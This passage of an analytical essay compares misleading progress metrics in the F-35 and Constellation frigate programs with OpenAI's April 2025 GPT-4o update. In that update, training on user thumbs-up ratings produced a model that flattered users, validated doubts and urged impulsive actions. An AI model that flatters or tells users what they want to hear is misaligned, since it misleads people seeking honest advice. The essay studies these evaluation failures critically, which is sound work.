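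DCMA calculated that the development budget might run out in fiscal year 2011 at the current rate of spending, but the contract ran until October 2014. Spending would therefore have to drop steeply, and soon, to keep the overrun to 5 percent. A team of Pentagon cost analysts had already concluded that Lockheed's plan to reduce its engineering staff was too optimistic, according to *WSARA 2009* (Arnold, Byun and colleagues, 2010), a study the Pentagon commissioned on the causes of the F-35's cost growth.

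The cost data themselves were in doubt. On December 10 a DCMA contracting officer formally rated one company's earned value system "NON-COMPLIANT." The public copy omits the company's name, but it was probably a major supplier, because DCMA discusses Lockheed's own system separately. DCMA and Lockheed had also agreed to postpone a follow-up review of Lockheed's system that month because it seemed unlikely to pass. DCMA was considering whether to revoke Lockheed's certification, which would show every other Pentagon buyer that the system was deficient.

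A deficient system can still produce accurate figures, but the government can't be confident in them, and DCMA's forecast began with Lockheed's figures. The same report thus rated the program's earned value performance green while DCMA was pressing Lockheed to repair the system behind the rating.

Finally, DCMA expected the program's sixth schedule revision in mid-2010.

Anyone who read all 15 pages would have learned most of this, but someone who saw only the table would have concluded that deliveries were late and that cost and schedule were fine. The inspectors deserve credit for the text and the red ratings, but they lost the most information when they reduced the cost forecast to a color.

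### Why 97 percent and 39 percent were both correct

DCMA also counted tasks. The schedule called for Lockheed to complete 149,719 development tasks between October 2001 and the end of November 2009. Lockheed completed 145,894 of them in that time, a ratio of 0.97. DCMA treated anything below 0.95 as a warning, so the program passed.

In November, however, the schedule called for 942 tasks, and Lockheed finished 340 of them, or 36 percent. Over the 12 months in DCMA's chart, it finished 5,302 of 13,529 scheduled tasks, or 39 percent.

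These figures are compatible because a late task still counts toward the cumulative total once it is finished. DCMA's November report put the total through October at 145,115, so it rose by 779 during November. Lockheed finished only 340 of the tasks due that month, and most of the other 439 completed tasks were presumably left over from earlier months.

The cumulative ratio measures how much of the work due since 2001 is complete, and the monthly ratio measures how much of this month's work was finished on time. Neither directly shows whether the backlog is growing, which a manager would also want to know.

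The counts in successive reports show that Lockheed was falling further behind schedule. Between the end of August and the end of December 2009, 3,794 more tasks came due and Lockheed completed 3,215, including late ones, or about 85 percent as many. The backlog therefore grew 17 percent in four months, from 3,476 tasks to 4,055, while the cumulative ratio fell only from 0.976 to 0.973.

The 39 percent figure makes the program look worse than it was, because Lockheed eventually finished most of its late tasks. But the 97 percent figure is far more misleading about the program's state at the time, because eight years of completed work outweighed anything that happened in a single month. With about 1,127 tasks coming due in an average month, Lockheed could have stopped work for more than three months before the ratio fell below 0.95.

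The ratio moved so little that a mistake in it was hard to notice. DCMA's March 2010 report repeats November's task counts but labels them as running through February, and the resulting ratio of 0.97 looks normal.

Counting tasks also gives a minor drawing change the same weight as an aircraft's first flight. DCMA had a better schedule indicator, based on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finish date. It measured only the remaining work, so work completed years earlier could not inflate it. In November the critical path had 1,220 days left and was 110 days late, which gave an index of (1,220 − 110)/1,220 = 0.91. The index had been 1.03 in December 2008 and had fallen as low as 0.87 in October.

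### When the plan itself changes

The December report gives Lockheed's CPI as 0.952 and its schedule performance index as 0.974, both "since replan." The replan dated from June 2008, so the indexes covered only about the last year and a half of a contract that had begun in 2001. Starting afresh removed the earlier cost overruns and delays from the indexes, but it also made them more sensitive to recent work, which was already costing more than the new plan allowed.

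Lockheed was also measuring itself against an over-target baseline, a working budget larger than the one in the contract. Like other new baselines, it made the forecast overrun smaller.

The development budget had grown by 40 percent since October 2001, and DCMA's forecast was about 47 percent above the original budget. The green rating was based only on the difference between the forecast and the current budget, so it didn't reflect the earlier growth. Some of that growth probably paid for work the government had added, so it would be unfair to call all of it an overrun.

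Dates can move in the same way, sometimes without a formal decision. In November 2009 DCMA complained that the program had begun to measure progress in its charts and management briefings against frequently revised deadlines instead of the official schedule. The official schedule called for one test aircraft, BF-3, to make its first flight by May 13, 2009. The deadline had since been revised to October 26, and the program expected the flight on December 8, which would make it 43 days late by the revised deadline and 209 days late by the official schedule. DCMA stopped using its own charts of progress toward first flight and instead published a table of delays against the official schedule. BF-3 first flew on February 2, 2010.

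That month Lockheed concluded that it had too little time and money to finish development, and it asked for another new baseline. As part of this, it proposed to set earned value, planned value and actual cost equal to one another for nearly all the work. Both performance indexes for that work would then be exactly 1.0, whatever had happened before. Lockheed also asked to explain far fewer of its variances until the new baseline was ready. On February 23 the program office agreed to reset the figures and partly granted the request to explain fewer variances.

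Rebaselining is legitimate when the old plan no longer describes the work. In 2004, for example, the Pentagon approved a new baseline after engineers found that the F-35 was too heavy and redesigned its wing, bulkheads and center fuselage. A new plan should also rest on a new estimate, preferably from people outside the project.

The original plan must remain on record, along with the date and reason for each change and the cost and schedule variances that the reset erased. Otherwise, nobody can later work out how far the project has departed from that plan. The same is true when an AI company revises a capability threshold.

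The F-35's measured cost growth depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Arnold and colleagues put the average cost of an aircraft, including its share of development, at $61.8 million in the 2001 baseline and $97.1 million in the Pentagon's 2009 report to Congress, both in 2002 dollars. The increase was 57 percent from the 2001 baseline, but only 12 percent from the baseline approved in 2007, which was $86.5 million.

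By 2010 the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to report large cost increases to Congress, classed growth as "critical" if it reached 25 percent over a program's current baseline or 50 percent over its original one. The F-35's growth over its current baseline, set in 2007, was below even the 15 percent threshold for "significant" growth, but its growth over the original 2001 baseline was critical, so the Pentagon had to justify continuing the program.

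### The restructuring and the loss of certification

On February 1, 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that a more senior officer would replace the head of the program, Major General David Heinz. According to the Air Force Test Center's *F‑35 Joint Strike Force Office Restructured*, Gates also withheld $614 million in performance fees from Lockheed, saying taxpayers should not bear the whole burden of fixing the program.

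Later that month the Pentagon ordered a restructuring. It extended development flight testing by 13 months, added four aircraft to the test program, and cut planned purchases over the next five years by 122 aircraft. By December 2009 Lockheed had delivered only 4 of 13 test aircraft, and the program had flown 10 percent of the test flights planned for that year.

The decision followed a department-wide review that drew on three independent teams. One of them, the cost analysts who doubted Lockheed's staffing plan, had first reported in 2008, when the program office expected development to need another $2.4 billion and one more year. The team's estimate was up to $7.4 billion and three years. The Pentagon had this more realistic forecast more than a year before DCMA's green rating in December 2009. Even the 2010 restructuring was more optimistic than the team's latest work, which suggested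 that flight testing could need up to 30 extra months.

Most of the growth in unit cost came from production, and DCMA's rating covered only Lockheed's development contract, so the critical breach does not prove that the rating was wrong. The development budget is a closer comparison, although it also includes the engines. Between December 2008 and the budget request of early 2010, the estimated cost of development rose by 7 percent, from $46.2 billion to $49.3 billion, and the expected completion date slipped by 18 months, to April 2016. The green rating was therefore perhaps a little generous on cost and plainly wrong on schedule.

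Arnold and colleagues attributed 23 percentage points of the 57-point increase in unit cost to errors in the original 2001 estimate. The largest error, worth 14 points, was in labor rates. The program's estimators had used the Pentagon's standard inflation figures, as its rules required, although DCMA and Lockheed had already agreed on higher rates. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the government's actions mattered significantly more than Lockheed's performance. Comparing costs with the plan each month can show that they are too high, but not that the plan was unrealistic from the start.

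Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told senators that "all milestones are now defined and award fees will be tied to them," as AIN's *Lockheed Martin rebuts F-35 critics on cost, progress* (2010) reports. The fees gave Lockheed a reason to meet the milestones, but the A-12 had shown that officials may sign off on milestones before the work is complete. The Pentagon approved yet another baseline in June, but its own test office, DOT&E, concluded in its fiscal year 2010 review that development would need more time and resources than that baseline allowed.

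In October 2010 DCMA withdrew its certification of Lockheed's earned value system at Fort Worth, citing the company's slow progress in correcting deficiencies. DoDBuzz's *EVMS Sword Hangs Over F-35* traces the dispute to a 2007 audit. John Young, an earlier acquisition chief, had threatened to withhold $10 million over the problem but found he lacked the legal authority. Lockheed said the withdrawal "does not reflect any new findings," which meant that the Pentagon had known of the deficiencies for about three years.

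DCMA restored the certification in December 2013, six years after the audit that found the problems. In Lockheed Martin's announcement, *Earned Value Management System Is Recertified* (2013), a DCMA official praised the company's "genuine commitment" to correcting them over the previous year.

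## The Constellation frigate: counting documents instead of finished design

When the US Navy approved construction of the frigate *Constellation* in August 2022, it reported that the ship's basic and functional design was 88 percent complete. Three years later, after adopting a stricter measure of progress, it reported 87 percent. The first figure was too high because the Navy gave the shipbuilder partial credit for every design document it submitted, including some with no design in them. DCMA's task counts on the F-35 were also flawed, but they covered tasks that Lockheed had finished.

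The Navy planned to buy up to 20 frigates for more than $22 billion, starting with the *Constellation*. In April 2020 it hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine, an Italian-owned shipyard in Wisconsin, to design and build the first ship, with options for nine more. To save time and reduce risk, the shipyard would adapt a frigate that the Italian navy already operated. The Navy wanted the two designs to be 85 percent the same, but by 2025 they had only about 15 percent in common, according to TWZ's *Troubled Constellation Frigate Is Now At Least 759 Metric Tons Overweight*.

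### Why the design should come first

Shipyards build large ships in blocks. Before anyone builds a block, designers have to settle the hull and its steel structure and decide where pipes, cables and ventilation ducts will run. They also need firm information from suppliers about the equipment's size, weight and power needs. This stage is called basic and functional design. Detail design then turns the results into work instructions for each block.

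Late changes are expensive because the blocks depend on one another. A heavier generator, for example, may need a stronger foundation and thicker cables, and the cables may run through several other blocks. Making the change in a computer model takes engineers some time, but on a half-built ship, workers may have to cut open steel they have already welded. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) found that leading commercial shipbuilders finish the functional design before starting construction, and finish the detail design of each block before starting on that block. The Navy let its shipbuilder start construction without doing either.

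The Secretary of the Navy certified to Congress, as the law required, that the frigate's basic and functional design was complete. Shelby Oakley, the GAO director who oversees its shipbuilding audits, told a Senate subcommittee that the certified figure was 88 percent (Oakley (2025), in *Navy Shipbuilding*). GAO concluded that the Navy had met the legal requirement, so the law evidently allowed the Navy to certify an unfinished design as complete. Navy policy also lets the official who approves a shipbuilding program choose how to measure its design progress. The frigate program's measure left out the 3D model, which GAO regards as essential evidence that a design is stable.

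Navy leaders relied on this measure when they decided that construction could begin.

### Half credit for an empty document

The shipbuilder had to produce 511 functional design documents, such as drawings, diagrams and specifications, to adapt the Italian ship to American weapons and standards. Navy engineers reviewed each document, sent back comments, and approved it once the shipbuilder had resolved them. This often took several rounds.

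The Navy counted a document as 50 to 75 percent complete once the shipbuilder submitted it, even before approval and regardless of its quality. Navy engineering officials told GAO that some documents arrived largely incomplete and that some had no design content. The Navy counted such documents as 50 percent complete.

The officials said the shipbuilder submitted the empty documents because it wanted to meet the contract's deadlines. Any document that met a deadline also raised the Navy's metric, so the company had no need to try to inflate it, and GAO does not accuse the company of trying.

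The shipbuilder stood to lose money in the long run from starting construction too early. The government would pay 70 percent of the lead ship's costs above the target, up to a ceiling of 120 percent of the target, and the shipbuilder would generally absorb the rest. By December 2023 the shipbuilder's cost estimate had passed that ceiling. But it might face a submission deadline within weeks and not have to pay for rework until years later. The Navy may not have wanted to look for a lower figure for design completion either, since it had already ordered two more frigates by the time it approved construction of the first.

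The structural design shows that documents could be submitted long before they were approved. It made up a fifth of the overall design and had 26 supporting documents. In July 2022, a month before construction began, the shipbuilder was still responding to more than 170 critical comments on one of them. A year later, program officials described the structural design as highly mature, although most of the 26 documents were still incomplete.

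By February 2024 the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, and 343 remained open. As an illustration, not the Navy's own calculation, suppose that all documents count equally and each open document earns 50 percent credit. The metric would then be (168 + 0.5 × 343)/511 = 66 percent, although the Navy had approved only 33 percent of the documents.

| Credit for each open document | Reported progress |
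|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 75% | 83% |

Under the same assumptions, a shipbuilder that submitted 511 blank documents would score at least 50 percent.

In August 2023 the Navy's program reported that the functional design was 92 percent complete, according to a GAO assessment that TWZ quotes. The highest figure in the table is only 83 percent, so the Navy presumably gave some documents more weight than others, or added credit as the reviews went on.

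The program had forecast 100 percent by that month, but the figure had risen only four points in a year. That should have worried people, because once a shipbuilder has submitted nearly all its documents, the metric can rise much further only if documents pass review. A figure stuck around 90 percent suggests that few are passing.

### What happened at the shipyard

By September 2023 the shipbuilder had completed 3.6 percent of the ship's construction, but the schedule called for 35.5 percent. It had started building some blocks before finishing their detail design, so it had to risk expensive rework or wait for the drawings. In November 2025 the ship was still about 12 percent complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026).

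The ship was also getting heavier. In October 2023 the shipbuilder reported that the design weighed over 10 percent more than estimated in June 2020. By July 2025 the growth exceeded 1,100 metric tons, and the Navy had considered accepting a slower ship. GAO attributes the growth partly to starting construction with gaps in the design, and partly to the Navy and shipbuilder underestimating the work of adapting a foreign ship.

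Delivery was due in April 2026 under the contract. In December 2023 the Navy reported a forecast of December 2027, and four months later a Navy review estimated delivery in 2029, about 36 months late. Oakley put the lead ship's estimated cost growth at more than $200 million.

The metric did not cause all of this, since miscounting drawings doesn't make them late. Senator Roger Wicker complained in 2024 that almost 70 percent of the requirements had changed since the Navy signed the contract. The Navy had also started building an earlier class, the Littoral Combat Ship, before finishing its design, so it might have started the frigate early even with an accurate figure. GAO's narrower conclusion, that the metric obscured the state of the design and contributed to the premature start, seems right.

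The Navy also had better evidence than its metric. By November 2022, three months after construction began, it had concluded that the shipbuilder was unlikely to deliver on time. In May 2023 it wrote to the shipbuilder that the design was not far enough along to meet the schedule. The reported figure still reached 92 percent that August.

The Navy's reviewers had the information to count approved documents and unresolved critical comments, and that count would have exposed the problem before construction began. Tracking progress on the most important documents would also have helped. In July 2022 the shipbuilder expected to close 47 priority documents, many of which affected other parts of the design, by January 2023. By October 2023, nine months after the target date, it had closed 15, and the list had grown to 70. Program officials said the longer list reflected a sharper focus on critical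 documents, not extra work, but 15 was still less than a third of the original 47.

### The Navy's case for partial credit

Program officials told GAO that they had chosen partial credit because it showed progress better than a yes-or-no measure would. Their reasoning had merit, because a yes-or-no measure gives the same zero to a drawing that needs one last correction and a drawing that nobody has started. A manager who sees 33 percent under such a measure cannot tell whether the remaining documents need another month of work or three years.

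But the Navy's rule did not solve this problem. Two shipbuilders could each have 168 approved documents, while one has also submitted 343 nearly finished drafts and the other 343 blank ones. A yes-or-no measure would give both 33 percent. Half credit for submission would raise both to 66 percent, so they would look twice as far along and the manager still couldn't tell them apart.

Partial credit could be informative if reviewers based it on a document's content, perhaps on how many critical comments remained. Reporting one count of documents submitted and another of documents approved would be simpler, because nobody would have to decide how much credit a half-finished drawing deserves. GAO found that commercial shipbuilders generally judge readiness by design approvals, the completeness of suppliers' information and the availability of materials, rather than by a calculated percentage.

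### A stricter rule and a lower figure

In May 2024 the Navy agreed to take the quality of documents into account. By August it had adopted the kind of yes-or-no measure it had argued against, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. Documents now earned full credit if they were approved and none otherwise.

| Date | Reported design progress | How the Navy scored documents |
|---|---|---|
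| August 2022 | 88% | Partial credit on submission |
| August 2023 | 92% | Partial credit on submission |
| December 2024 | 70% | Credit only on approval |
| September 2025 | 87% | Credit only on approval |

The reported figure fell by 22 points between August 2023 and December 2024, despite another 16 months of design work, because the Navy had started measuring progress better. Unlike the new baselines on the F-35, which had made that program look better, this change made the frigate program look worse. Anyone who saw only the trend would have thought the design was going backward, and officials who expect that reaction have a reason to keep a bad metric.

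The 70 percent figure should also be read with some caution. If all documents counted equally, the Navy approved about 190 in ten months, after approving 168 in nearly four years. The Navy had sent additional engineers to the shipyard, so this is possible, but the program may also have weighted the documents differently. The new rule puts more pressure on the Navy's reviewers, since only their approval can now raise the figure. GAO does not report that the reviewers lowered their standards, but on the A-12 the Navy had approved contract items before the work was complete.

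A percentage also doesn't show which documents are missing. The Maritime Executive's *Constellation-Class Frigate is Three Years Late, 13% Overweight* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the designers were still revising the general arrangement drawings, on which every other part of the design depends.

Officials had expected to stabilize the design by late spring 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the program office considered it 87 percent complete that September. Navy officials replied that they had validated the design's maturity in May 2025 and, in June, the program's readiness to increase production. They may have, but only if they counted an unfinished design as "mature." The Navy had used "complete" just as loosely in 2022.

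### Why the Navy canceled four ships

On November 25, 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan announced that the Navy was moving away from the *Constellation* class. It canceled the four ships on order that the shipyard had not begun and kept the first two under review. TWZ's *Constellation Class Frigate Program Cancelled By Navy Secretary* (2025) reports that Phelan called the need to grow the fleet faster a key factor. In December he also said that the frigate had 80 percent of a destroyer's cost and 60 percent of its capability, so "you might as well build destroyers."

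GAO notes the Navy's explanation but calls the cancellation a predictable result of a flawed acquisition strategy, because the Navy had committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before finishing the basic and functional design. Neither Phelan nor GAO attributes the cancellation to the metric. Even if the Navy had measured design progress perfectly, the frigate could have cost too much for what it could do.

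In February 2026 the Navy moved the two remaining ships from a fixed-price contract to one that generally reimburses the shipbuilder's allowable costs, which shifts more of the financial risk to the government. The Navy also plans a replacement frigate based on a Coast Guard cutter. Officials say they will leave the cutter's design largely unmodified, but they had also expected to make only limited changes to the Italian design.

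### Counting activity and verifying results

An activity measure counts what people have done, such as submitting documents or holding reviews. To verify a result, someone with the authority to reject the work has to check it against a standard. The Navy combined activity and verified results in one percentage, which looked like a measure of finished design.

Activity counts are still useful, especially when they are low. The Navy cannot have approved a drawing that the shipbuilder has not submitted, so a low count of submissions is a reliable warning. A high count is much weaker evidence of progress, because the drawings may be flawed or blank.

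A rule can have the same problem as a number. In July 2025 the Navy said it had revised its criteria for starting work on a block to include an assessment of the block's detail design. But GAO points out that the criteria do not require the design to be complete, so officials could find it unfinished and still approve construction.

An AI company that reports running hundreds of safety tests on a new model is, too, reporting how much work it did. A test counts toward the total even if it could not have detected a dangerous ability or the company ignored the result. Readers would learn more from the results and what the company changed because of them, and more still if an outside evaluator had repeated the most important tests.

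Similarly, a regulator who counts how many companies have published safety frameworks learns only that the documents exist. To find out whether the promised safeguards work, someone has to try to get past them. And if a framework requires a company to test a model before release but does not say which results would block the release, the company can comply and still release the model, whatever the results.

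## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and ignored doubts

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days after finishing the rollout, the company began withdrawing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in tests before release, and users in a trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but they had no number to support that impression.

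The Navy's frigate metric was misleading because it gave credit for blank documents. OpenAI's figures had no such flaw, as far as outsiders can tell, and users did like the update.

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from two OpenAI blog posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much longer explanation on May 2. The second post is unusually candid, but both are the company's own account, written within days of the episode.

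### What changed in training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. The April version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

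The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but neither post includes an experiment that isolates the cause.

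### What the checks showed

OpenAI put the update through its usual review, which included offline evaluations and A/B tests. In an offline evaluation, testers run a model on prepared prompts, without live users. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares the results.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
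| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some found its behavior slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific result published |
| Small A/B test | User ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

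The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned people who set out to do harm. Sycophancy can hurt a user with no malicious intent, such as someone who describes a bad plan and sincerely wants an opinion.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had a standard against it in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while." Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process.

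A test for sycophancy was feasible. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes one method, in which an automated grader counts the considerations a chatbot offers for and against the choice a user already favors. Running a similar test on the old and new versions of GPT-4o would probably have exposed the change before launch.

### Why the A/B test was weak evidence

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users to train the model, then used user ratings and preferences in the A/B test to judge whether it was good. If users tend to reward agreement, both steps favor a more agreeable model.

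Suppose, as an invented example, that a user's rating is the sum of a response's usefulness and a bonus for agreeing with the user.

| Version | Usefulness | Bonus for agreement | User rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| New | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

Training on ratings pushes the model toward answers that get higher ratings, and the A/B test then confirms that users rate the new version higher. Both results are accurate, but the model has become less useful. The A/B test shows that the training worked on live users and broke nothing obvious, but it can't show that higher ratings were the right goal, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

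Later research supports the assumption that people reward agreement. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people who talked once with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or reconcile. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again.

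This casts some doubt on OpenAI's first proposed remedy, giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Some people will tire of flattery, and measuring over a longer period would show that. But others may keep coming back for it, which would count in its favor.

### The launch and the withdrawal

The GPT-4o update did well in evaluations and A/B tests, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call."

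The doubts were vague. Some testers worried about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. That makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend than Betti's decision on the A-12 to discount a forecast based on the contractors' own figures. OpenAI's mistake was to treat user approval as an answer to the testers' concern, since people can like a model that has become less honest.

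The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to withdraw the update fully, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Fortune quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the withdrawal was complete for free users and that paid users would follow.

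Altman had also written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. If so, the problem began before April 24, and withdrawing one update may not have removed all of it.

OpenAI corrected its mistake in days, while the Pentagon took years to correct the F-35's schedule. A company can restore an old model far more easily than a shipyard can rebuild a hull. But OpenAI's fast correction depended on releasing the update to everyone and seeing what happened.

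### What OpenAI changed and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

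The first published results came in August 2025, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052, a drop of 64 percent. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with free users and 75 percent less common with paid users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so this indicator, too, was both a target and a measure. It is a better target than a thumbs-up because it is at least meant to measure the right behavior. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations is also reassuring, since a model that had only learned to pass the offline test should have improved less there. But OpenAI did not say whether it used the same grader for training and for the published measurements. If it did, none of the results would include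 the kinds of flattery that the grader failed to detect.

There is less evidence on OpenAI's 2026 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, cover new default models for ChatGPT, but neither has a section on sycophancy. Both include a related test of emotional reliance. The new models scored slightly worse on it than their predecessors, though OpenAI did not consider the differences statistically significant. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers of these two system cards can't tell whether the 2025 improvement has lasted.

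Outside studies disagree about the wider trend:

- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared 102 models from 17 companies, including models available in September 2026, and found no trend toward more sycophancy.
- Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known behaviors on 20 models. Nearly half had practically vanished from newer models, but sycophancy had grown.
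- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

The studies used different models and prompts, so their results can all be correct. None suggests that the industry has solved the problem. In the *Science* study, 11 models endorsed users' behavior 49 percentage points more often than people did.

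An average can also hide higher rates of sycophancy in the conversations that matter most. Willison quotes Anthropic, a rival AI company, as finding sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol also tested OpenAI's promise to let bad behavior block a release. In simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had designed to be difficult, 90.1 percent of the model's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7 percent for the previous model. The violation rate had tripled. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline in compliance was statistically significant but launched the model anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in bad responses in online experiments and would investigate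 the discrepancy.

This decision was more defensible than the one in April 2025, because the online experiments checked for harmful responses as well as user satisfaction. Sol also did better than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 85.2 percent. But a trial with live users can easily miss a change that affects only rare conversations, and conversations about self-harm are presumably rare. OpenAI again released a model when one of its checks showed a problem and the data from live users did not.

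### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On May 14, 2025, twelve days after the second post, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a public web page of safety scores. It was a literal safety dashboard, where visitors could choose a test and compare the company's models on it.

The Hub covered four kinds of test:

| Test | What it checked | How close scores were to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
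| Disallowed content | Whether a model produced harmful material or refused harmless requests | Nearly perfect on the standard set by August 2025 |
| Jailbreaks | Whether prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training succeeded | 93 to 99.9% safe on a version of one Hub test in the GPT-5 card |
| Hallucinations | How often a model got facts wrong | Far from it, with error rates of 40 to 52% for four leading models on one test in the GPT-5 card |
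| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeyed the right instruction when several conflicted | From 0.15 to 0.93 at launch |

The last row comes from eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More’* (2025). Some of the Hub's tests still separated good models from bad ones, so its scores were not all perfect.

The Hub did not measure sycophancy, the failure OpenAI had just explained in two blog posts. If the Hub had existed in April, its scores would probably have looked normal throughout the episode. It also left out OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, which the company reported elsewhere, and it did not count incidents among users. OpenAI openly called the Hub a "snapshot" based on a subset of its tests. A visitor who skipped that explanation could easily have mistaken the Hub's four kinds of test for an overall safety rating.

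#### The case for publishing scores

System cards describe a model at launch, while OpenAI meant to keep publishing results on the Hub. Regular publication lets outsiders see whether a new model is worse than the last one. A company that commits to the same tests every time can't quietly drop one after a bad result. OpenAI has disclosed unfavorable results, such as the self-harm scores of August 2026, and critics can argue about that launch only because the company published the numbers.

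A test has to stay the same for people to compare scores over time, but it then eventually becomes too easy, or "saturated," as AI researchers call it. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its standard test for disallowed content no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing it. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's new model resisted 99.99 percent of attempts to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI had retired two older tests because recent models had saturated them.

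A score near the maximum may mean that models have become safer, that the test was never hard, or that developers trained their models on similar prompts. Small differences between high scores can still matter. A model that is safe 99.5 percent of the time fails a third as often as one that is safe 98.5 percent of the time, but the two look almost the same on a chart from 0 to 100.

OpenAI replaced its saturated tests with harder ones, built from cases in which its models had responded badly. The new scores were more informative but could no longer be compared with those from earlier years. Scores can change considerably even within a few months, as the original GPT-5.5 Instant shows.

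| Test of GPT-5.5 Instant (higher is better) | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Self-harm in simulated conversations | 0.913 | 0.839 |

On the August version of OpenAI's self-harm test, GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant. But its score of 0.901 looks slightly worse than the 0.913 that GPT-5.5 Instant received in May, on an earlier version of the test. OpenAI rightly warns readers not to compare scores across system cards and reruns older models on the current tests. The old scores should also stay public, for the same reason that the F-35's original baseline should stay public.

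#### Whether OpenAI still updates the Hub

When the Hub opened, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that OpenAI intended to update it with "major model updates." OpenAI probably revised it at least once, since *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a personal tutorial from early 2026, lists a version of a factual test that was not in the launch text. There is little sign that OpenAI has kept the Hub current since then.

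OpenAI now publishes its safety results on another site, *Deployment safety*, which had entries from late October 2026 or later. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages, recorded that OpenAI's main safety page directed readers there. The site lists system cards, so anyone following one measure over several years has to open many documents and check whether the test has changed. But OpenAI now publishes cards for fairly small updates, whereas in April 2025 it did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance.

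### When a tester's doubt should delay a release

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had disliked an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the company should have known at the time to listen to them. Human judgment can also be worse than an automated score. When OpenAI checked the automated grader that looked for factual errors in GPT-5's responses, human reviewers agreed with it 75 percent of the time. A closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

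Blocking a release whenever any tester has doubts would be unworkable. Suppose 20 testers try each update, and each has a 10 percent chance of disliking a good one. If they judge independently, 88 percent of good updates (1 − 0.9²⁰) will draw at least one objection. The company would release few updates, or the testers would learn to keep quiet. But only about 4 percent of good updates would draw five or more objections, so the number of objections matters, and OpenAI has said only that "some" testers had doubts.

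OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative evidence but did not specify how much evidence is enough or who decides. A usable rule would have to settle both in advance. For example, one mild objection might be logged for staff to check after release, while several independent objections, or a single one about serious harm, would delay the launch for a few days of testing.

Testers would need to write down their doubts before they saw the A/B results, and attach the conversations that worried them. A specific report, such as "it praised a business plan that I had written to be terrible", is easier to investigate than "it felt off". Someone not responsible for the launch date could give the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and count how often each version praised them.

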